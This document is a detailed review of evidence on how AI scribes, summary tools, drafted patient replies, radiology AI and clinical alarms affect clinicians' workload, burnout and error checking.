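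*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these, 47% omitted relevant clinical information, 42% contained hallucinations (statements the AI had made up) and 10% contained inaccuracies. The omissions were mostly in the history and physical examination, while the hallucinations and inaccuracies were mostly in the plan. Few of the errors could have done serious harm.

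GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may invent less. Doctors at Stanford gave feedback on 100 hospital summaries drafted by the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Some of the difference may be due to the reviewers, since busy doctors probably notice fewer errors than researchers looking for them. Omissions were the most common error in both studies.

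A fluent AI draft is hard to check because its errors read as smoothly as the rest, whereas a gap or clumsy phrase in a colleague's hurried note might prompt a question. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) warn in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 21 studies, that clinicians may not read polished AI text critically. Omissions are even harder to catch, especially when the doctor has seen twenty patients that day and may not remember this one well.

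UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports that reviewers at Stony Brook University compared AI-drafted and human discharge summaries for 60 long hospital stays. They preferred the AI version in 95% of cases and found fewer omissions in the AI summaries than in the human ones, though both kinds contained errors.

### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

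Physicians with either scribe reported better wellbeing than those without one. On the 400-point task load scale, DAX users scored 39.9 points lower than the usual-care group, and Nabla users scored 31.7 points lower. On a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, they scored 0.32 and 0.23 points lower, respectively. Both Nabla results narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX users seem to have felt at least as much relief as Nabla users even though DAX saved them no measurable time, so the relief can't depend only on time saved.

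The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these averages include many visits without a draft. They also said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Wellbeing was a secondary outcome, and the researchers want larger trials at several centres to confirm the improvement.

The University of Wisconsin tested an ambient AI scribe in a stepped-wedge trial, in which all participants eventually get the scribe, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Sixty-six practitioners, about three-quarters of them physicians, started in three waves over 24 weeks. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the scribe lowered a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and saved about 22 minutes a day on notes.

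Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.28. Although the interval excludes zero, the rise did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The trial had two main outcomes, and the researchers split the usual 5% error allowance equally between them, according to slides by Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health*. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the p-value for fulfilment as 0.04, above the resulting threshold of 0.025.

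The effect on work outside normal hours is less certain. This work initially appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction was only 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and no longer statistically significant. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, claims that the scribe cut documentation by 30 minutes a day. That may be the initial after-hours figure rather than the 22 minutes.

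Almost everyone in the Wisconsin trial completed the surveys, which is a strength. But all the participants had said beforehand that they were willing to use the technology, so the trial can't show how reluctant doctors would fare.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) studied 160 volunteers at Duke University who used two scribes, one after the other, in random order. Product B saved 3.19 more minutes a day in notes than product A. It also gave users more satisfaction, by 0.60 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Burnout fell by similar amounts with both products. Because everyone in the trial used a scribe, the randomisation supports only the comparison between the two products. The fall in burnout is a before-and-after result and is open to the same doubts as any other.

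### Before-and-after surveys of volunteers

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports that the share of clinicians with burnout at six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The study had no comparison group. In another survey, at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare, burnout fell from 51% to 29%, according to UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*.

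Studies like these probably overstate the benefit. Clinicians are most likely to volunteer when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later even without a scribe. Volunteers also tend to like new technology. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a pilot at NYU Langone Health, describes its 22 volunteers as likely to be more receptive than other clinicians. Clinicians who hope to keep the scribe after the pilot also have a reason to give it a good report.

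People who give up on a product may skip the second survey. The six health systems enrolled 451 clinicians, but the analysis includes only 263. If burnout didn't change among the other 188, the fall across everyone enrolled would be just under eight percentage points instead of 13.

The percentages also make the change look larger than the scores do. The average burnout score in the six-system study fell by only 0.47 on a 10-point scale. A small improvement can move many people below the threshold for burnout if they started just above it. The table compares changes in scores with the full range of each scale.

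| Study | Measure | Scale | Change | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, DAX | Mini-Z (higher is better) | 10 to 50 | +2.83 | 7% |
| Los Angeles, Nabla | Mini-Z | 10 to 50 | +2.69 | 7% |
| Los Angeles, DAX | Task load | 0 to 400 | −39.9 | 10% |
| Los Angeles, Nabla | Task load | 0 to 400 | −31.7 | 8% |
| Los Angeles, DAX | Work exhaustion | 0 to 4 | −0.32 | 8% |
| Los Angeles, Nabla | Work exhaustion | 0 to 4 | −0.23 | 6% |
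| Wisconsin | Exhaustion and disengagement | 1 to 5 | −0.44 | 11% |
| Wisconsin | Fulfilment | 1 to 5 | +0.14 | 4% |
| Six systems, uncontrolled | Burnout | 10-point | −0.47 | About 5% |
| Six systems, uncontrolled | Task load from notes | 10-point | −2.64 | More than 25% |

A change of 10% may matter more than it sounds, because few people start with the worst possible score. The Wisconsin practitioners averaged 2.49 before the trial on a scale with a minimum of 1, so a fall of 0.44 was nearly a third of the possible improvement. The DAX result for task load is almost exactly the 40 points that Harry, Sinsky and colleagues linked to 33% lower odds of burnout, though their survey couldn't show cause. The largest change in the table comes from the study with the weakest design, and from a question about notes alone, where a scribe ought to make the most difference.

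Gong and colleagues combined three studies of scribes and found that work exhaustion fell by 0.35 points on average. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting might lie, ran from a drop of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33, so another hospital could see a large benefit or none. They rated the certainty of the burnout evidence as low because it came from a few studies of early volunteers.

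### Time spent in the record

A larger study measured time in the electronic record instead of relying on clinicians' opinions. It compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, across five US health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall, according to TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*. After-hours use of the record didn't differ significantly between the groups.

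Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, 27.3 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of users did so. Healthcare in Europe's *Do AI scribes prevent clinician burnout* quotes the lead researcher on the value of helping clinicians use scribes often. That may be good advice, but clinicians chose how often to use a scribe. The frequent users may have had visits better suited to one, and a doctor with more complicated visits might save no time by using it more.

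Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks such modest savings are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout found in earlier research (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*). The Los Angeles results for DAX are consistent with her view. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they paid more attention to patients and felt less stress. Not having to type while a patient is talking may make a doctor's workday easier even if it is no shorter.

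Time savings also depend on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of each adult patient with an AI scribe, but only 1.8 minutes with a human one. The human scribe had presumably done some of the checking. Since its trial, UW Health has cut the number of practitioners using virtual scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its virtual scribe costs by $4.4 million. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up an existing scribe, so its results may not apply to all the practitioners who have since stopped using one, and some of them could have more work than before.

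### UCLA's trial of chart summaries

Chart summary tools save doctors reading rather than writing, by condensing a patient's earlier notes into a summary to look at before the visit. In early 2026, UCLA tested a tool from Epic, its electronic record supplier. Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in August, and Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises them.

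The trial followed 284 outpatient clinicians for 90 days. Clinicians with the tool ended with a task load 27.4 points lower on the 400-point scale (7% of its range). Their work exhaustion was 0.24 points lower on a 4-point scale (6%), and their overall burnout was 0.20 points lower. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter.

It also produced 74,474 summaries, but clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of them, and the rate fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Among users, 57.1% had concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limits. Users gave the tool a net promoter score of −22, which is the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would speak against it. A conference abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association reported a score of +58 for an inpatient summary tool from Epic, among 22 clinicians at Inova Health System.

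The tool lowered clinicians' task load even though they rarely used it, which is surprising. If half of the 284 clinicians had it, they averaged about 74 interactions each over 90 days, or less than one a day.

The summaries may help most with a few difficult patients. A doctor might ignore nine summaries and be very glad of the tenth because it saved her from reading years of notes about a patient she had never met. She may also worry less if she knows she can get a summary when she needs one. The usage count may be too low if it leaves out clinicians who read a summary on the screen without clicking on it.

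Expectation is at least as plausible an explanation. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive*, states that clinicians knew which group they were in and lists their own rating of task load as the main outcome. Clinicians who expect a tool to lighten their work may rate the work as lighter, and those who have to wait for it may be disappointed and rate theirs as heavier. Either reaction would create a difference between the groups even if the summaries had no effect.

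The group with the tool also got more attention. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists an educational module, a tip sheet and weekly town halls for the first three weeks. Doctors might feel better because of this attention to their paperwork rather than the tool. A fairer comparison would give the other group the same meetings and a different improvement to the record, such as a better search box.

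Yesil Science attributes low use to distrust and says that worried clinicians must check every summary. The results don't establish either claim. A doctor who distrusts a summary may not open it, which adds no work, and one who isn't worried may read it without checking it. Use could also be low because most patients were already familiar to their doctors and had short records.

Errors are a burden for some users. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of summaries and judged 45% not thorough enough. The pilot did not establish that the summaries reduced mental effort. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on 147 summaries identified 46 omissions and five hallucinations but liked the tool overall.

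### Discharge summaries and the feeling of saving time

The Stanford pilot shows that a doctor's impression of time saved can be far from the measured time. For ten weeks, 11 hospital doctors received nightly emails with AI-drafted summaries of their patients' stays. They could use, edit or ignore the summaries, and used them in 57% of 384 discharges.

More than 65% of the doctors thought the AI drafts saved time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and wasn't statistically significant. If that average includes discharges in which doctors ignored the draft, the saving when they used one might be about five minutes, still far below 15.

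People probably judge time partly by effort. Correcting a draft summary at the end of a patient's long stay feels like a smaller task than writing one from scratch, even if it takes almost as long. A doctor may also compare the draft with the worst summary she remembers writing. A hospital can't work out its savings from comments like those in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, where one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day and another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

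Work exhaustion in the Stanford pilot fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers called clinically meaningful. They think the drafts helped by reducing mental effort, since the drafts hardly saved any time. That fits the scribe trials, but the pilot had no comparison group and only ten doctors answered the survey. Burnout scores rose for two of them, and cognitive load rose for three. The average can therefore improve even when drafts make the work harder for some doctors.

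### Drafted replies to patients

AI can also draft replies to patients' messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center got an answer 29.5% sooner when clinicians used a draft, but average response times rose by 8.6% after the center introduced the tool. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The researchers also thought that reviewing every draft added to clinicians' mental burden and may have discouraged them from using the tool.

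The tool did not meaningfully reduce clinicians' after-hours messaging, and they did more after-hours work on messages that arrived outside clinic hours. The researchers advise caution because the after-hours data were weak. Doctors may be more tempted to open their inboxes in the evening when replying looks easy. A manager who looked only at how quickly patients got replies would mistake this evening work for a success.

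### Less effort or less checking?

A doctor can feel less tired because she no longer has to write notes, or because she has stopped reading the AI's drafts properly. Both would lower her exhaustion score, but only the first would be good for patients.

The time savings are not conclusive, because they depend on how long doctors spend reviewing the notes. A doctor who sees 16 patients in a day and saves the average 16 minutes of documentation would lose the entire saving if she spent one more minute checking each note. The total time saved doesn't show whether that extra checking is needed.

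Gong and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire. Hospitals would learn more from records of edits and review time, but these can be misleading too. The table shows invented figures for one doctor's 300-word notes, which each take 90 seconds to read at 200 words a minute.

| | First month | Third month, if the drafts improve | Third month, if she checks less |
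|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 drafts | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors left in the signed notes | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Average review time | 110 seconds | 95 seconds | 30 seconds |

A clinician may make half as many corrections by the third month because the drafts have improved or because she is reading them less carefully. A supplier could present the drop as proof that its product has improved. Review time helps to distinguish the two explanations, since 30 seconds is too short to read a 300-word note properly. But a long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the note may be open on the screen while she answers the phone.

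The hospital can only be sure if somebody counts the errors left in signed notes. A reviewer would compare a random sample with recordings of the visits, if patients agree and the hospital still has the recordings. Checking twenty notes a month from each of several clinics would show whether errors were increasing. The hospital could also test individual doctors with planted errors, but it should plant them only in notes from simulated visits, never in real records.

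The Wisconsin researchers assessed the quality of thousands of notes, which scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Their slides list an LLM as the judge. An LLM can score far more notes than people could read, but it may miss some of the same kinds of errors that the scribe makes. The scores also don't show how many errors doctors had corrected before signing.

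The kind of edits doctors make also matters. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients were associated with*, summarises research by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. If the supplier fixes the scheduling errors, the number of edits will fall sharply without harm, but a decline in clinical edits when the drafts are no better may mean that doctors have stopped checking them.

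Links to sources can also leave a record of checking. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe a tool that searches and summarises records and links each claim in its answers to the original data. If such a tool logs clicks on the links, the hospital can see how often clinicians follow them. The log can't show whether clinicians notice omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

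A trial could combine these measures with the usual wellbeing surveys. If exhaustion fell most among doctors who kept finding errors, the likelier explanation would be that notes took them less effort. The hospital should worry if exhaustion fell most among doctors whose review times had dropped sharply, because they may be checking less carefully. The surveys should also cover how tiring the visits were, since a doctor may feel better because she can look at her patients, not because she checks drafts differently.

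### Choices for a hospital

Use of AI drafts should be voluntary, at least at first. Nearly all the evidence of benefit comes from people who wanted an AI scribe, and some of the Stanford doctors found their work harder with drafts. Clinicians should also be free to decline a draft for a particular visit. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where doctors used an AI scribe for 11.2% of eligible patients, mostly less urgent cases without an interpreter. That may have been sensible, and a target of 80% would push them to use drafts where they had found them least helpful.

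Doctors need to know what they are checking for. NYU Langone defined a good hospital summary as complete, concise, cohesive and free of inventions. It advises setting such standards before introducing a tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Because omissions are so common, doctors could note two or three essential points during the visit and look for those first.

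Doctors' schedules should still include time to review AI-drafted notes. At 90 seconds a note, reviewing notes for 16 patients takes 24 minutes, ideally in short gaps soon after the visits, while the doctor still remembers them. A doctor who has to review all 16 at home will have more trouble spotting what is missing and will still be working in the evening.

The hospital also has to decide who gets any time saved. In the five-system study, clinicians with a scribe saw half a patient more each week, worth $167 a month in revenue. A manager who expects larger savings may add far more visits than that. One extra 20-minute visit a day would use up the average saving and leave another note to check. The Stanford researchers warned that pressure to see more patients could cancel the benefit, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

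The hospital could promise before the launch not to change appointment numbers for the first six months, since this will be harder to agree on once the finance department has calculated the time saved. It could then compare measured time, exhaustion and errors in signed notes with the baseline. Doctors who want to see more patients could still do so. Studies of scribes have rarely lasted more than three months, so the hospital should repeat the measurements after a year, when the scribe is no longer new and doctors may have grown used to signing its drafts.

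## Wellbeing when staff must check findings, alerts and automated devices

The relief that doctors reported in the scribe trials may not extend to staff who supervise image readers or alarms. An ambient scribe takes over a task that many doctors dislike, whereas these systems usually add one, because somebody still has to read the scan or look after the patient. Nurses also have to respond to a ventilator alarm immediately, while doctors can check a drafted note after the clinic.

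Supervising devices that rarely go wrong can be tiring because staff have to keep watching while nothing happens. Other devices can be tiring because they sound so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore them.

### Watching for rare faults

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the experiments Bainbridge cited, people could maintain effective visual attention for about half an hour, but a closed-loop anaesthesia system may run for four hours without a fault. The anaesthetist's hands are idle, but vigilance takes effort because she has to keep returning her attention to the display when nothing on it prompts her to look. She can't relax either, since a fault could harm the patient within minutes.

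A more reliable device makes it harder to keep watching. Suppose an anaesthetist uses the device for one operation every working day. If it develops a fault in one operation in 50, she will see four or five faults a year. If the rate is one in 1,000, she may go more than four years without seeing any, and could reasonably start to feel that watching is pointless.

Designers add alarms so that people don't have to watch constantly, but an alarm that goes off too easily creates a different problem.

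### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Alarm fatigue sets in when staff hear so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop noticing or responding to them. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death at a prestigious US hospital that the press reported in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

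Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one from their monitors about every four minutes, as well as those from neighbouring beds.

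Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Counts from other units vary widely, partly because some researchers used computer logs and others had people note what they heard. The table includes two counts cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, one from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and one from a children's unit. The others come from Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, and from *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*.

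| Setting | Number of alarms | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, San Francisco | 187 audible alarms per bed per day | 88.8% of serious rhythm alarms false |
| Johns Hopkins, Baltimore | 350 per bed per day, and 771 in one intensive care unit | Not broken down |
| Children's intensive care | 2,176 in a week | 68% false, 26% set off by staff handling the patient, 5% led to a change in treatment |
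| Coronary care, Brazil | 10.6 an hour | 53% from monitors, 47% from pumps, ventilators and other devices |
| Gynaecological surgery | 11.7 per patient | 71% about the equipment, 29% about the patient |

In the Brazilian study, infusion pumps, dialysis pumps, ventilators and heart-assist balloons together produced 199 of the 426 alarms in 40 hours of observation. A hospital that improved only its monitors would leave nearly half the alarms on such a unit unchanged.

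People who hear many false alarms come to expect more of them. A nurse in San Francisco who assumed that every serious rhythm alarm was false would have been right almost nine times in ten, and each false alarm would have given her more reason to keep assuming it. This is a sensible response to any single alarm, but over a month it would have meant ignoring about 1,400 true ones. Telling her to take every alarm seriously would not help much if she has 187 to respond to in a 12-hour shift.

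*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, which is more than four hours of a 12-hour shift. It also reports that a nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient while on duty. For a nurse with one patient, that would allow about 40 to 100 seconds per alarm. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives the same range per patient per day, so the number in a single shift may be closer to half that.

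Some evidence links alarm fatigue to burnout. In *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, Wang, Chai and Fan (2026) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.55, higher than the 0.49 between work-family conflict and burnout. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 0.75, so alarm fatigue might share anywhere from 7% to 56% of its variation with burnout. Results also varied greatly between studies, and every study questioned nurses only once, so it is unclear whether alarms wear nurses out or nurses who are already worn out find the same alarms harder to bear.

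*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though with 70 participants it could easily have missed one. Asking nurses how much alarms bother them can also mislead, because a nurse who no longer notices alarms may feel little stress and say she is coping well while her patients are at greater risk.

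### Devices that do something unexpected

A device can also surprise staff when it is working as designed, which aviation researchers call automation surprise. For example, many infusion pumps don't stop after delivering the programmed volume, but switch to a trickle that keeps the vein open. A nurse who glances at the running pump may assume that the patient is still getting the full dose. If the drug was supporting the patient's blood pressure, the nurse may not realize that the dose has fallen until the pressure drops.

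A ventilator helping a patient breathe may start giving breaths by itself after a long pause in the patient's breathing. Some models return to the earlier setting once the patient breathes again, while others must be reset by hand, so experience with one model can mislead a nurse about another. In closed-loop anaesthesia, forehead muscle activity can make a patient seem less deeply anaesthetised than she is, and the system may respond by giving more of the drug.

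The monitors in San Francisco had a similar problem. When the heart signal was noisy, they displayed a silent message. If the noise continued, they sounded a continuous tone and stopped checking for dangerous rhythms. A nurse who mistook the tone for another false alarm and silenced it could have left the patient unmonitored for those rhythms without realizing it.

Surprises like these may affect wellbeing even when no patient comes to harm. The intensive care nurse who rated her confidence at three out of ten on an unfamiliar ventilator might stay at the bedside through her break because she doesn't know what the ventilator will do next. The fact sheet for each device should therefore explain what the device does when a bag runs out, a sensor fails or a patient stops breathing.

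### Two surveys of Chinese radiologists

Staff must respond to an AI image reader's findings even though it makes no noise. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists across China between May and October 2023, with a response rate of 89.4%. They compared 3,017 who used AI regularly or consistently to interpret images with 3,709 who used it infrequently or never.

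The AI users typically read 131 images a day, against 100 for the others, and were much more likely to work in the largest hospitals. Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike. After weighting, 40.9% of AI users and 38.6% of the others had burnout. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). If AI caused the difference, there would be about one extra case of burnout for every 43 radiologists who used it.

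The usual headline figure is an odds ratio of 1.20, meaning the odds of burnout were 20% higher among AI users. This makes the difference look larger than the percentages do, since 40.9% and 38.6% alone give an odds ratio of about 1.10. The higher figure comes from a model that adjusted for factors such as workload and job satisfaction.

Two details fit the idea that AI adds work. The odds ratio was higher for consistent use (1.39) than for regular use (1.17). The difference was almost entirely in emotional exhaustion, with hardly any in detachment from patients. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which AI shortened reading times for chest X-rays when it found no abnormality but could lengthen them when it found one.

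The link did not differ significantly by workload. The odds ratio for consistent use was 1.60 among radiologists with a high workload and 1.73 among those with a low one, which gives little support to Liu and colleagues' statement that the link was particularly strong in the high-workload group. The link did differ significantly by acceptance of AI. Consistent use had an odds ratio of 2.50 among radiologists with a low opinion of AI or little knowledge of it, compared with 1.30 among those who were more accepting.

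Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, reached the opposite conclusion, that encouraging the use of AI helps to prevent burnout. They surveyed 522 radiologists and technicians at 68 Chinese public hospitals between February and July 2024, and found that those who had used AI for longer had less burnout. The correlation was −0.112, so the length of AI use shared just over 1% of its variation with burnout. Even if the link were causal, it would be far too weak to justify buying AI for the sake of staff wellbeing.

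The two results may not contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues asked how often radiologists used AI, while Deng and colleagues asked how long ago they had started. A radiologist who has used AI all day for three years would count as a heavy user in the first survey and a long-standing one in the second. Perhaps heavy use is tiring, but people get better at it with time. Or perhaps the radiologists who found AI exhausting had left or stopped using it, so the long-standing users were the ones it suited.

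Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, review both surveys and also suggest that length of use may explain the disagreement. They add that the Maslach inventory is less well validated in China than in the United States. This is a fair reason to doubt the percentages, but it doesn't readily explain why the surveys found opposite results, since both used a Chinese version of the inventory.

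Because there is so little direct evidence, Parikh and Lexa also looked at whether AI reduces known causes of burnout, such as workload, lack of control and isolation. They found no convincing evidence that it does. In one review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging, most of those that measured time reported a saving, but three pooled analyses found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or possible conflict of interest.

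They also point out that normal scans are quick to read and give a radiologist some rest between difficult ones. If AI takes over the normal scans, she may spend the whole day on complicated cancers and post-operative brains. She could then go home more tired despite reading fewer scans, and measurements of time would not show this.

### Why these surveys can't show the cause

Both surveys were cross-sectional, meaning each person answered only once. At least three explanations could account for the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. AI might tire radiologists. Exhausted radiologists might turn to AI for help, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Or hospitals with too many scans and too few staff might both buy AI and burn people out. Weighting reduces this last problem but can't remove it, because a workload score from 0 to 5 leaves out much of what makes a department a hard place to work.

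*Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 3,666 radiology residents in China. Those who worked more than 48 hours a week were more willing to use AI, but those with symptoms of burnout were less willing (odds ratio 0.71) and more worried that it would reduce the demand for radiologists (odds ratio 1.89).

If burned-out radiologists avoid AI when they can, that could explain Deng and colleagues' result even if AI protects nobody from burnout. The same avoidance could also have led Liu and colleagues to underestimate how much AI tires people. Burnout may also have given some radiologists a low opinion of AI, which would be another explanation for Liu and colleagues' finding on acceptance.

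These surveys can't separate such explanations, but a randomised trial of image readers, like the Wisconsin trial of scribes, could. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?* reports that Dratsch, who ran the mammography experiment described earlier, and his colleague Beste think the present evidence doesn't justify strong claims that AI reduces burnout. The evidence doesn't justify strong claims that AI causes burnout either.

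### Perceived risk among physicians

In a newer survey, *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 961 physicians in four regions of China about generative AI, which includes chatbots and other LLM products. The survey ran between September and November 2025. Burnout affected 60% of those who mostly used generative AI at work, 69% of occasional users, 67% of those who rarely used it and 65% of those who never did. After adjustment, Guo and colleagues found no link between frequency of use and burnout.

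They contrast this with the result from Liu and colleagues, which they describe as about generative AI, although Liu and colleagues asked about reading images. There is no reason to expect the same result in both cases, because a physician usually chooses when to open a chatbot, while a radiologist may find the AI's marks already on the scan.

Physicians' opinions about AI were more closely linked to their wellbeing than their use of it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 80% higher odds of burnout (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.21). Physicians who thought AI more useful were more likely to feel fulfilled at work, but not significantly less likely to be burned out.

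The risk scale had only three questions, which asked whether AI might harm patients, worsen inequality in healthcare, and lead patients to rely on it instead of a professional. None asked about the physician's own work, so the result doesn't prove that checking AI burns doctors out. Even physicians with burnout averaged 2.86 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint, so most weren't especially alarmed. Exhausted people may also take a gloomier view of new technology, as Guo and colleagues accept.

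The evidence on fatigue from checking comes from interviews with ten physicians. Some described what Guo and colleagues call a "verification tax", and one said that constantly comparing AI outputs with clinical reality might be harder work than not using them. Another said that any time saved went into producing more. Worry about legal responsibility came up too. These accounts help identify what to measure, but they can't show how common the experience is, because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately recruited people such as frequent users with work exhaustion and doctors on heavy night rotas.

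Among physicians who worked three or more night shifts a week, the odds of burnout were 14 times as high for those who used generative AI as for those who never did. This estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 81. The analysis tried to adjust for about a dozen other characteristics, but only 112 physicians worked that many nights, and only 28 of them never used AI.

An invented example shows how unstable such a figure is. If 78 of the 84 users and 15 of the 28 non-users had burnout, the odds ratio would be about 11. With three more burned-out non-users and three fewer burned-out users, it would be less than 5. Guo and colleagues argue that the lower end of their interval still confirms a greater vulnerability, but they compared many subgroups, and one or two will often stand out by chance. This odds ratio isn't a good reason for a hospital to ask its night staff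 how they find a new system, though there are good reasons to do so.

### Nurses who feel watched

Nurses often have less choice than doctors about which systems they use, and data from those systems can show managers how nurses work. In August 2026, the market research firm Black Book surveyed 202 nurses. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 63% said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting outputs. Some of the extra work comes from disagreeing with a system. More than half spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or other departments, and 57% had to write extra notes to explain exceptions.

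Sixty-five percent of respondents felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Half had changed the timing of their records or the order of their care to avoid a negative flag, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI.

This is weak evidence. Even in a random sample of 202, each percentage could be off by about seven points, and nurses who are annoyed about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. Some of the questions also don't establish whether AI is the cause. A nurse may feel watched because of the electronic health record, which logged her actions long before her hospital bought any AI.

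The results are still worth testing locally, because they suggest a problem that a burnout questionnaire would miss. If a nurse delays entering a breathing rate until she has time to deal with the alert it might trigger, the ward's records will look better even though its deterioration score is based on worse data. Before trying to stop workarounds, a manager should ask which alerts staff are using them to avoid. A third of the nurses in the survey said they were less willing to report a near miss, so she may get more honest answers if she promises not to use them in anyone's appraisal.

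### Who gains and who loses

Some staff do report feeling better. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) studied Limbic Access, a chatbot that questions people who refer themselves for talking therapy in the NHS. It then sends the practitioner a report with the patient's symptom scores, level of risk and most likely problems. The researchers asked 131 practitioners how they felt about assessments with and without such a report.

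Practitioners rated their wellbeing at 4.7 out of 6 with the report and 3.8 without it, and their cognitive load at 3.5 with it and 3.9 without it. The main advantages they reported were feeling better prepared and finding it easier to finish on time. The difference in how easy they found the work was greater among those with more assessments.

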